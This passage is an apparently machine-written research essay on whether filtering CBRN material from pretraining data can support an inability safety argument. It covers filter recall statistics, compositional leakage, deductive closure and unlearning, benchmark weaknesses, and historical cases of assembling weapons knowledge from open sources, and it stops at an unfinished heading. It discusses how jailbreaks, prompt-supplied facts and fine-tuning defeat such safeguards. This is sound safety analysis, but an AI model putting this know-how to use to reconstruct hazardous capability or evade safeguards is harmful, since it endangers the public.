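# Hazardous capability reconstructed from benign documents in filtered training data

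## What a document filter removes and what an inability argument needs

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, along with reference works, code and scientific papers. A small part may deal with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Pretraining data filtering is the attempt to remove that part before training starts, so that the model never learns it.

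Some companies already filter their training data. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Developers give few details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Even with better checks, a model trained without documents about weapons still learns from chemistry textbooks, ordinary laboratory protocols and a great deal of general science, and it may be able to work out from these some of what the filter removed.

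### How a document filter works

Training corpora are too large for people to sort by hand, so software does it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a web corpus of 409,935,485 documents to train models that were small by commercial standards. A document-level filter judges each training document on its own and keeps or removes it as a whole. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a classifier (a small language model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text) scores each document for harmfulness, and the developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

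O'Brien and colleagues add a step before the classifier that takes less compute. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, and documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. The rest go to the classifier or, in the strictest version, are discarded. The filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the last stage of training when the classifier's cut-off was 0.0105, and 2.02% when it was 0.5.

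A filter's precision is the share of the documents it removes that are hazardous, and poor precision makes a model less useful. Its corpus recall is the share of the hazardous documents in the corpus that it removes, and a safety claim would depend on this figure. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The word list of O'Brien and colleagues, used without the classifier, had a recall of 98% on both of their test sets, with a precision of 58% on one and 44% on the other, which included more ordinary web pages. On the main corpus, the word list alone removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 34 million, many of them presumably harmless.

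The safety claim here is an inability argument, a structured case that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, whatever anyone asks of it. It is one kind of safety case, a form of reasoning borrowed from safety engineering. The argument is appealing because the usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a jailbreak gains an attacker little if the model lacks the knowledge. They were arguing for unlearning, which removes certain knowledge from an already trained model, but the point also applies to filtering.

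Inability is also hard to establish. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies therefore could not make an inability argument for those models. Such an argument has to cover every way a model might gain the capability, whereas a filter's recall measures only the share of hazardous documents it removes.

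### What 300 caught documents show

Suppose a developer runs the filter over 300 documents known to be hazardous, and it catches all of them. This doesn't establish a recall of 100%, because a filter that misses a few hazardous documents in every thousand would often catch all 300 too. The developer should therefore ask how high the filter's miss rate could be while still giving it a fair chance of a perfect score.

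If the filter misses a fraction *m* of hazardous documents, the chance that it catches 300 in a row is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *m* ≈ 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The perfect score therefore supports a recall of about 99% or better. If the corpus held 200,000 hazardous documents, the filter may have missed up to about 2,000. These residual hazardous documents stay in the training data.

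Enlarging the test set lowers the bound only slowly. If the filter caught all of 3,000 hazardous test documents, the bound would fall to about 200 residual documents. To bring it below one document by this rule, the developer would need more than 600,000 hazardous test documents, three times as many as the corpus contains.

All of this assumes that the 300 are a random sample of the hazardous documents in the corpus. That is optimistic, because somebody had to find them, and the documents that people find easily may also be the ones that classifiers find easily. A recall figure measured on one kind of text may also not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had language models write both the harmful and the harmless examples. Their best classifier achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96 on this synthetic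 test. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. Nearly all of the expert-labelled examples that O'Brien and colleagues had were scientific papers, so they had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to widen the range.

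Even if we ignore the sampling problem and assume that recall is exactly 100%, so that every hazardous document is removed, the textbooks and protocols all remain, because recall counts only hazardous documents. A cell biology textbook is not a hazardous document, so the filter is right to keep it.

Developers try to remove hazardous documents while keeping ordinary science in the training data. Chen and colleagues looked for a filter that lowered scores on dangerous questions without lowering scores on ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples of hazardous papers and general biology. In one version, they replaced the removed documents with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of science in the data roughly steady. Their final training stage drew on about 31 million academic texts.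 Even if every document that the strictest filter removed from that stage had been academic, more than 22 million of these texts would have remained.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model not to know that Ada and Tomas are cousins, and a perfect filter removes every document that says so. The remaining corpus still includes a birth notice that names Ada's mother, Ruth, a school newsletter that mentions Tomas's father, Karl, and an old obituary of a baker that lists Ruth and Karl among the baker's children. Each document is about something else, so no sensible filter would remove it on its own, but together they show that Ada and Tomas are cousins. This is derivable knowledge, because it follows by reasoning from what remains. If every mention of Tomas's birthday has also been removed, a model can't work out the date from the family tree and would have to read it somewhere.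 That is contingent knowledge, which also includes whatever people can only find out by experiment.

It is an open question how much of a real hazardous capability is like the cousins and how much is like the birthday, and much of the dispute about filtering depends on the answer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a rival technique and calls filtering a blunt instrument. It also acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

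### Four sources of remaining capability

A model trained on filtered data can still get hazardous capability from four sources, each of which calls for different evidence. One is the hazardous documents the filter missed, which number 2,000 in the example. Corpus recall is direct evidence about these.

A document filter can also miss a hazardous sentence inside a document it classifies as benign. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted a line or so of French, and later found that they could get basic French out of it. One method that Chen and colleagues tried scores a document by its density of dangerous names, so a single bad paragraph in a long book barely changes the score. Splitting documents up helps somewhat. The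 classifier of O'Brien and colleagues reads long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores too high. Rathi and Radford go further and filter individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Recall doesn't reveal these misses, because it is measured on a test set of hazardous documents, which leaves out mostly harmless books.

A benign component is a piece of knowledge that is harmless and useful alone but is one of the pieces that a hazardous capability needs. Compositional leakage is hazardous capability that a model gains by combining or inferring from benign components, rather than from hazardous documents left in the training data. The two sources are hard to tell apart in measurement, because a filtered model that knows something it should not gives the same answer whether the cause is leakage or a few documents that the filter missed.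 Rathi and Radford train their classifier to recognise text that contains the unwanted knowledge, although they would prefer to remove text that builds the unwanted capability. They note that some training data builds the capability without containing the knowledge. Improving a filter's recall of hazardous documents cannot reduce compositional leakage, because benign components do not count as hazardous documents.

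The remaining source is material that someone gives the model during use. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers. The model answered from training alone in the closed-book form and had the relevant abstract in its prompt in the open-book form. The filtered models did well on the open-book form, so they could evidently use a passage about a subject they lacked knowledge of. Writing separately on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien calls filtering alone insufficient for models with public weights, since attackers can put the missing knowledge into the prompt or train the model further on it. O'Brien also expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve.

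O'Brien and colleagues argue that if dangerous text is easy to find by searching, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for text that is ready to read, but it is less convincing when the model helps by identifying which harmless things to look up and showing how they fit together.

### Three moments of combination

A model can put together the pieces from these four sources at any of three moments.

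The facts can first be combined during training. A model may absorb the birth notice, the newsletter and the obituary, and later answer "cousins" immediately, without any of the three in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts seen only in training. The combined knowledge is already in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before anyone uses the model.

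A model can also combine facts in its written reasoning when it answers. Asked how Ada and Tomas are related, it can write down who Ada's mother is, who Tomas's father is, and that these two parents were siblings, then conclude that Ada and Tomas are cousins. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers have improved their systems by letting them use more computing power on such intermediate steps before a final answer, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. This complicates an inability argument based on the training data, because what a model can derive from the data may depend on how long it is allowed to work, even though the data is fixed once training ends.

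The third moment comes when the model works with tools. An agent, meaning a model that can search, run programs and act on the results over many steps, may detect that a piece of information is missing and find it. Reasoning alone can't produce Tomas's birthday, but a single search might. So tool use can bring in contingent knowledge as well as give the model more room to combine what it already has.

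A test that covers only one of these moments gives little evidence about the other two, which affects how to interpret the test that most filtering studies rely on.

### The usual test and its weaknesses

Researchers can't publish an exam on how to build a weapon, so they use a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge close to the hazard. The standard one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues. Its questions are multiple choice with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. The paper reports 4,157 questions, with 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The versions now in use are somewhat smaller, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about 1,270, 1,990 and 408 for the same subjects. Despite its name, WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions.

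Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, to test knowledge that is a precursor, a neighbour or a component of something dangerous. They dropped any questions that experts flagged as sensitive, including 122 biology questions too hazardous to publish. They then tested two models on these private questions, before and after unlearning, and the scores were close to those on the public set. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous *knowledge*, at least for these two models.

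A score on the biology test is no evidence about a model's ability to carry anything out. O'Brien and colleagues say that the test measures factual knowledge, and that real capability may need other things, such as interpreting images or working with tools. Li and colleagues write that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps a weapon requires, but that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. The inference from a low score is doubtful here, because their procedure doesn't let the model write out any reasoning. The software takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. A low score therefore shows that the model did not have the answer ready, but not whether it could have reached the answer with a page of reasoning.

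The choice of questions adds to the gap. Where a hazard has several components and some have ordinary uses, Li and colleagues preferred to ask about the mainly offensive ones. This was reasonable, because they did not want to encourage anyone to remove useful science from models. But compositional leakage arises from combining the harmless components, which the benchmark largely leaves out.

Shortcuts can also raise scores on the biology part. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When they gave three language models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, which is 31.8% of the set, and removing these left a "robust" version of 868 questions. They also made a version of 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together, and the software measures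 the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

Shortcuts make it especially hard to tell whether a filtered model has reconstructed missing knowledge. A score of 40% on the full biology set is well above chance, but it need not mean the model has pieced that knowledge together, because a rule that uses no biology scores higher. Even the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 73% on the items that can be answered without reading the question, compared with 43% on the rest.

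A last weakness is that each study relied on the same source to build or test its filter and to judge whether the finished model was ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from the papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues generated their harmful test documents from the benchmark's questions. A kind of hazard that the benchmark's makers left out could therefore go unnoticed at every stage.

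## Theory: when removed knowledge follows from what remains

Suppose a filter removes every hazardous document from a corpus and nothing else. The remaining documents and the rules of inference alone determine what a reader with unlimited time could still work out, so researchers can study this part of the problem theoretically, before training a model. Much of the theory comes from research on unlearning. It applies to filtering because unlearning tries to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the removed documents. Some of the theory is decades older and comes from database security.

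### Axioms and theorems

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's knowledge into axioms, the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. In its example, the axioms are Ear, Eye, Tail, Big, Striped and Gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, and a cat that is big and striped is a tiger. Anything that is big and striped and gallops is a zebra.

A developer now decides that the model must contain no knowledge of tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. All six axioms stay in the model because the permitted concepts depend on them. The developer could remove Big and Striped as well, but then the model would also lose the concept of zebras.

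If a model's knowledge of tigers has been removed, a user can restore it by writing in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and point out that it works even on a model that never trained on the forbidden material. They conclude that developers also have to screen what users ask and what models answer. They argue from examples and report no experiments.

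The tiger example is limited evidence of compositional leakage because the user supplied the definition. Without it, the model can describe a big, striped cat, but it can equally well describe a small cat that gallops. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and the model can't tell from the axioms alone which of them are real animals. Removing the theorem therefore did remove knowledge. Whether a model can recover a removed fact unaided depends on whether that fact follows from the remaining facts and the rules the model knows.

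### Facts, rules and closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make this condition exact. They write a fact as two objects and a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). A rule produces a new fact from facts of a certain form. One of their rules says that if Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child. (In real life Wyatt might be a stepson, so the rule is really a good guess, but they treat it as certain.)

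For a set of facts *K* and a set of rules *R*, the deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) is the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing more. To build it, one applies every rule, adds the results to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose a method removes the facts *U* to make a model forget a target fact *k*. Wu and colleagues say that the method has deeply unlearned *k* if

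*k* ∉ Ω(*K* − *U*, *R*),

which means that nobody can derive *k* from the facts that are left. If *k* itself is gone but is still in the closure, the unlearning is only superficial.

Corpus recall says nothing about the closure. To see this, take Ada and Tomas, the cousins from the previous section, and suppose the corpus contains these five facts:

1. Ruth is Ada's mother.
2. Karl is Tomas's father.
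3. Ruth and Karl are siblings.
4. Ada is the child of one of Elsa's daughters.
5. Tomas is the child of one of Elsa's sons.

Under Rule A, two people are cousins if a parent of one and a parent of the other are siblings. Under Rule B, a child of a woman's daughter and a child of her son are cousins.

Three more documents state directly that Ada and Tomas are cousins. The filter removes all three and nothing else, so its recall and precision are both 1. But the target still follows from facts 1, 2 and 3 by rule A, and also from facts 4 and 5 by rule B. The closure of the five remaining facts consists of those five and the fact that the filter removed.

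To prevent this, the developer has to break both derivations by removing at least one of facts 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of facts 4 and 5. Mathematicians call a set that contains at least one member of every group a hitting set. The smallest hitting sets here have two members, and there are six of them (three choices times two). Protecting one fact therefore requires removing at least two of the five harmless ones, or 40%. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015), a paper on databases, defines "resilience" as the smallest number of records that someone must delete before an answer no longer follows from the rest, so the cousins example has a resilience of 2.

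A document-level filter removes more than this. If each of the two facts appears in four documents, the filter has to discard eight documents with everything else in them. A removed fact may also be derivable from what remains. If a census page lists Ruth and Karl among Elsa's children, a model can derive fact 3 from it, and the developer has to break that derivation too. If a target has a hundred derivations with no facts in common, the developer has to remove at least a hundred facts.

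A perfect reasoner can still derive the target if any route to it remains. Deleting only fact 3 removes a harmless fact, and the target still follows from facts 4 and 5. A real model might miss one of the routes, so leaving fewer of them could still lower the chance that it finds any, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

### The cost of breaking every derivation

Wu and colleagues tested how well existing unlearning methods do this. They report two measures, recall (which is different from corpus recall) and accuracy. Both depend on a minimal deep unlearning set, which is a set of facts whose removal prevents the target from being deduced, but only if every fact in the set is removed. Recall is the share of such a set that the method removed, calculated for whichever minimal set it came closest to removing entirely. Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model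 still knows.

In the cousins example, the model starts with six facts, and each minimal set contains three of them, the target and one from each derivation. Removing only the target gives a deep-unlearning recall of 1/3 and an accuracy of 1. The filter's corpus recall for the same removal is 1.

For the experiment, the researchers invented 100 people, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They trained four models on the facts, the largest with 8 billion parameters, then used four common unlearning methods to make the models forget 55 family relations, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both measures. The best was gradient ascent, which trains the model in reverse to make a fact less probable. When it reached a recall of 0.8 for a single relation, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model retained 77% of the other facts. The losses were greatest among the other family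 relations.

Only a small part of that loss was logically necessary. Wu and colleagues say that deeply unlearning one fact can require removing more than ten, but ten facts are under 2% of the 700. The rest were lost because the unlearning methods cannot remove a fact without disturbing related ones. Filtering the data before training avoids this kind of damage.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, published in September 2026) describes a method that aims to remove a target fact and only as many other facts as necessary to stop a model from inferring it. The paper uses facts from the Harry Potter novels. For example, a model trained to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it from the fact that Arthur is the father of both. The method first searches for chains of facts that connect the two characters, partly by prompting the model and partly by extracting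 names from its internal layers. A language model is then used to filter out chains that don't support the target fact. Finally, an algorithm selects the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain, where a fact weighs more if the model's confidence in it is higher. Treating each derivation as a chain between two points in a network is a useful simplification because fast algorithms exist for cutting networks, while none are known for hitting sets in general.

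They tried this on two models with about 30 billion parameters each, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The first score for each model measures how much the known chains were weakened, from 0 (no change) to 1 (every chain broken). The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered as before.

| What the model had to forget | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby facts |
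|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

Gemma's perfect score is an artefact. A chain counts as broken when the model gets any fact in it wrong, and this version of Gemma had also dropped to zero on a general reasoning test. The minimum cut did much less damage but left many of Gemma's chains unbroken.

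Cutting only blocks the chains that somebody has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a reference network built from the novels gave 2,794. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and Wang and colleagues suspect that missed chains were part of the reason. Some derivations are not chains, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) offers a benchmark with other structures. The search covered a few novels, and the researchers could question the model. A developer filtering a web corpus would have to find the derivations among millions of documents, in sciences that nobody has written down as a list of facts and rules.

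Both experiments test whether the supporting facts remain, but neither shows that a model would combine them to make the inference. Experiments that plant scattered clues address that question.

### The inference problem in databases

Classified databases have had this problem for decades. In *NCSC Technical Report 005*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues describe the inference problem as users deducing secret information from data they are allowed to see. They stress that users can do this without breaking through any security mechanism, because the leak comes from the nature of the information itself. In the cousins example, information likewise leaked even though the filter made no mistakes.

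*Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a company that classifies salaries as top secret and ranks as secret, but pays everyone of the same rank the same salary. An employee who can see the ranks and knows their own salary can work out the salary of every colleague of the same rank. The company can prevent this by restricting the ranks too, but that hides data people need. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the restrictions that lose the least information is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. They considered an exact search practical for most databases, which have few dependencies like the one between rank and salary, but the developer of a language model can't assume that there are so few in its training data.

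They also note that knowing that rank determines salary isn't enough, because the employee also needs to know which salary goes with which rank. General knowledge can supply the form of an inference, but the inference still fails if a contingent fact is missing.

Information can also leak without strict deduction. Ashby and colleagues list abductive channels, where a secret could be proved if some further facts were assumed, and probabilistic channels, where the permitted data raise a secret's probability above an acceptable limit. The closure covers only strict deduction, so a fact outside it can still be easy to guess.

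Ashby and colleagues criticise the assumption, which many researchers had made to simplify the problem, that an adversary reasons only from what is in the database. Real adversaries also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. Miklau and Suciu (2004), in *A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange*, describe a famous example. A state agency had published medical records without names, but with each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. The researcher Latanya Sweeney compared them with a voter list and found that only one person matched William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. Each database had seemed safe on its own. A language model is trained on a large part of the world's common knowledge, so an analysis that looks only at the documents near a hazard will miss derivations that rely on documents elsewhere in the corpus.

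### What reasoning cannot supply

There is also a limit in the other direction. Miklau and Suciu call a secret *S* secure with respect to published data *V* if, for every possible value *s* of the secret and every possible content *v* of the data,

P(*S* = *s* | *V* = *v*) = P(*S* = *s*).

In words, seeing the data does not change the probability of any answer, so the secret and the data are statistically independent. This condition comes from Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy in cryptography. If the retained data meet it, a reasoner who sees them can do no better than guess the answer that was most likely beforehand. More computing power or a longer chain of reasoning makes no difference, because the reasoner can only turn the retained data into a guess.

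A combination lock with three settings and ten options for each has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. If the owner chose one at random and the filter removed the only note of it, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and a far better model has the same chance.

Now suppose that background documents narrow each setting to two options. For example, the owner might have once complained that most of the numbers on each dial were too worn to use. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 8, 125 times better than before, although no document gives a single setting. The combination contains about 10 bits of information, and the background documents supply about 7 of them.

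The bound applies to a single guess without feedback. Someone standing in front of the lock can try all eight combinations, or all 1,000 given enough time. If each dial clicks at the right number, 30 tries are enough even with no background. So the guarantee holds for a model that must answer from training alone, but it weakens when an agent or a user can test guesses and learn from the failures.

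Complete independence is also rare. Miklau and Suciu describe a company that sends one partner a list of names and departments and another partner a list of departments and phone numbers. Together the partners can't compute who has which number, but they can guess a person's number with a 25% chance of success if four people work in each department. By the strict definition, even a list of names alone reveals something about the phone numbers, because it suggests how many employees there are.

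Scientific facts are much easier to infer from one another than phone numbers are. If a filter removes a town's average July temperature, and the towns twenty kilometres to either side average 24 and 26 degrees, 25 is a good guess. The temperature is contingent knowledge, but the neighbouring values leave little uncertainty about it. For most scientific facts, it is therefore more useful to ask how far the remaining documents narrow the possibilities than whether the fact is strictly independent of them.

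A filter checks documents one at a time, but documents that are each independent of the removed knowledge can still reveal it together. Suppose one letter says that the first dial is set to the last digit of the owner's house number plus four, and another says that the house number ends in 3. If all house numbers are equally likely, either letter alone leaves ten equally likely settings, but the two together show that the dial is set to 7.

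### Missing mass and discovery

A model could plausibly guess some removed knowledge with better than chance accuracy, even when that knowledge doesn't strictly follow from what remains. Recent work tries to estimate, using only statistics of the training data, how much of this knowledge a model can reach.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) separates systematic facts, which follow from rules as in arithmetic, from arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. This is close to the difference between derivable and contingent knowledge. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate, from I. J. Good's 1953 paper on species frequencies. If many species in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. Likewise, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates the "missing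 mass", the chance that the next fact drawn from the same source will be new. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must make up false facts at roughly this rate.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, published in November, point out that true discoveries are also absent from the training data, so they too belong to the missing mass. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could hardly ever make one, because all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and the false ones vastly outnumber the true. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that the probability *D* that a model gives to discoveries satisfies

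α(1 − ρ)(μ − *e*) ≤ *D* ≤ β(μ + *e*),

where μ is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, *e* is the model's calibration error, and ρ is the fraction of its unseen guesses that fall outside the frontier. If α and β are both one half, the model can expect one false statement on the frontier for every discovery.

They tested the prediction by training two open-weight models on chemical formulas and asking for materials that entered a public database only later. The more one-off examples the training set contained, the more of the new materials the models found, even when the variety of the training set stayed the same. This effect disappeared when the models went through the second-stage training data three or five times, which also raised their calibration error. A similar test with DNA sequences gave the same main result. In the materials test, though, the prompt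 listed the chemical elements and described the crystal structure, which greatly narrowed the model's options.

A developer can't compute μ for a filtered corpus and use the upper bound as a limit on reconstruction, because the Good–Turing estimate needs a random sample and a filter removes one subject on purpose. In a corpus of 10,000 documents with one fact each, if 1,000 documents state a fact that appears nowhere else, the estimated missing mass is 10%. If a filter then removes 200 of those 1,000 because they concern a hazard, the estimate falls to 800/9,800, or 8.2%, although more is missing than before.

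The theory also assumes that each document contains one statement, but an obituary or a textbook chapter contains many connected ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues exclude any statement whose truth or falsity already follows from the training data, so their theory doesn't cover the cousins or any other strict derivation. They also acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. Even with good estimates, the bound would apply to a model's discoveries as a whole, while an inability argument is about particular discoveries that an attacker will ask for by name. *Innovation* (2026) drops most of these assumptions and proves that any model that gives some probability to unseen outcomes will very probably hallucinate. But nearly every language model gives unseen outcomes some probability, so the result can't separate a safe corpus from an unsafe one. The missing-mass work is a promising explanation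 of why models discover things, but it can't yet be used to judge filters.

### Which hazards filtering can prevent

Filtering works best against contingent knowledge that has little connection to the rest of the corpus, such as an arbitrary choice or a measurement result that no theory predicts. If the filter removes every copy, a model working from training alone can only guess. Corpus recall matters a great deal for such facts because a single remaining document can reveal the entire fact.

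Even a filter with perfect recall can't stop a good enough reasoner from reaching a conclusion that follows in several ways from ordinary science. The developer would have to remove benign components until every derivation was broken, and would lose whatever else depends on them. That loss may be acceptable for a narrow conclusion with one or two derivations, but if the conclusion rests on the core of a first-year chemistry course, the filter would have to remove the course material too.

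Most real capabilities probably need both knowledge that can be derived and contingent knowledge that can't. If a task takes five steps that anyone could derive and one lock combination that nobody could, the model's chance of completing the task is no better than its chance of guessing the combination. This gives developers a reason to concentrate on finding and removing the contingent pieces. But the protection fails if another method avoids the lock or if a user supplies the combination. It is also weaker when the task tolerates error. If 50 of 1,000 possible combinations open the lock, a blind guess works one time in 20.

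It is much easier to show that a removed fact can be derived from the remaining documents than to show that it can't. A single derivation refutes the claim that the model cannot know the fact. To establish that claim, a developer would need to account for every relevant fact and rule in the corpus, including plausible guesses that strict rules don't cover. A failed search for derivations is some evidence of safety, and its strength depends on the searchers' skill.

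The closure is also what a perfect reasoner could derive, and real models derive less. Some mathematical questions have stayed unsettled for decades even though all theorems follow from a few axioms. A hazardous conclusion may likewise follow from the textbooks and still be out of a model's reach in practice, but this becomes less likely as models improve. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention that while they were writing, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939.

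## Historical cases: people who assembled restricted knowledge from open sources

People are far from perfect reasoners too, but a few have used open documents to work out something that a government was keeping secret or that nobody had written down. The record is small and uneven, consisting of individual cases, some still partly classified, and a trial that provides contrary evidence.

### The Nth Country Experiment

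In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates to produce a credible weapon design without using any classified information. American analysts were worried about which "Nth country" would get the bomb next, and the physicists played the part of that country's scientists. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the project.

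David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might show the physicists whether they were on the right track. The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year, but the physicists, working part-time, took about three.

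Nobody built the device, but the design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the device would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The government still withholds the report's conclusions about how practical the design was.

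The laboratory had in effect applied a very strict filter to what three people could read, and they recovered the design knowledge anyway. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the wartime scientists. A filtered corpus would give a model the same advantage, since any history of the twentieth century mentions the bomb.

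It is harder to say how much of the design came from composition. The report discusses possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in the open literature, but the censors removed the substance of that discussion and the whole bibliography. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the physicists inferred everything from benign components or had a few leaked secrets, and developers have the same difficulty with filtered models.

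The three years are also a poor estimate of the minimum time needed to produce a design. The physicists admitted that they could have finished a different type of design much sooner, and that they chose the harder one partly because it was more interesting. But building a weapon takes more than a design. The report assumed that the imaginary country had factories and several hundred staff, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the largest barrier to proliferation.

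### The Progressive case

Howard Morland had much less training. He was a freelance journalist with a degree in economics and five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a political monthly, commissioned him to write about the secrecy surrounding nuclear weapons. He had no security clearance, but for six months he read public sources, toured weapons facilities and interviewed government employees, usually telling them what he was working on. His article described how a hydrogen bomb works and was partly meant to show that the secrecy was futile. When the editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government sued to stop publication.

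The government argued that it could censor even public information that became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated." The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material. A physicist who supported the magazine stated under oath that any competent colleague could derive the contents from an encyclopedia article.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction against publishing the article. He accepted that some of the material was scattered through public sources, but said the article also contained concepts he could not find in them. He found that the open literature suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the one in use.

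Warren gave considerable weight to Morland's own contribution, because someone had to recognise which information was relevant, ask the right questions and make "the correct educated guesses". He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example, he described a French team of physicists in the 1930s who overlooked an idea that now seems elementary, a mistake that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

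Warren relied on written statements and did not have the experts cross-examined, so his finding that key concepts were missing from the public record remained in dispute, and no higher court settled it. In September 1979 a newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had not seen Morland's design but had deduced his own, a less good one, from public sources. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

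Two amateurs working separately provide better evidence than one. But George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent years challenging his graduate students to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded.

Like the Livermore case, Morland's is not a clean example of working from open sources. A government employee may have told him something classified, by accident or on purpose. During the lawsuit, a researcher for the magazine's side also found a detailed weapons report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, a residual hazardous document that the government had declassified by mistake. A group of government-funded scientists complained that the lawsuit itself had confirmed that Morland's account was substantially right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. One such confirmation can greatly help a reader who has already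 narrowed the possibilities to a few.

### Classifying a compilation

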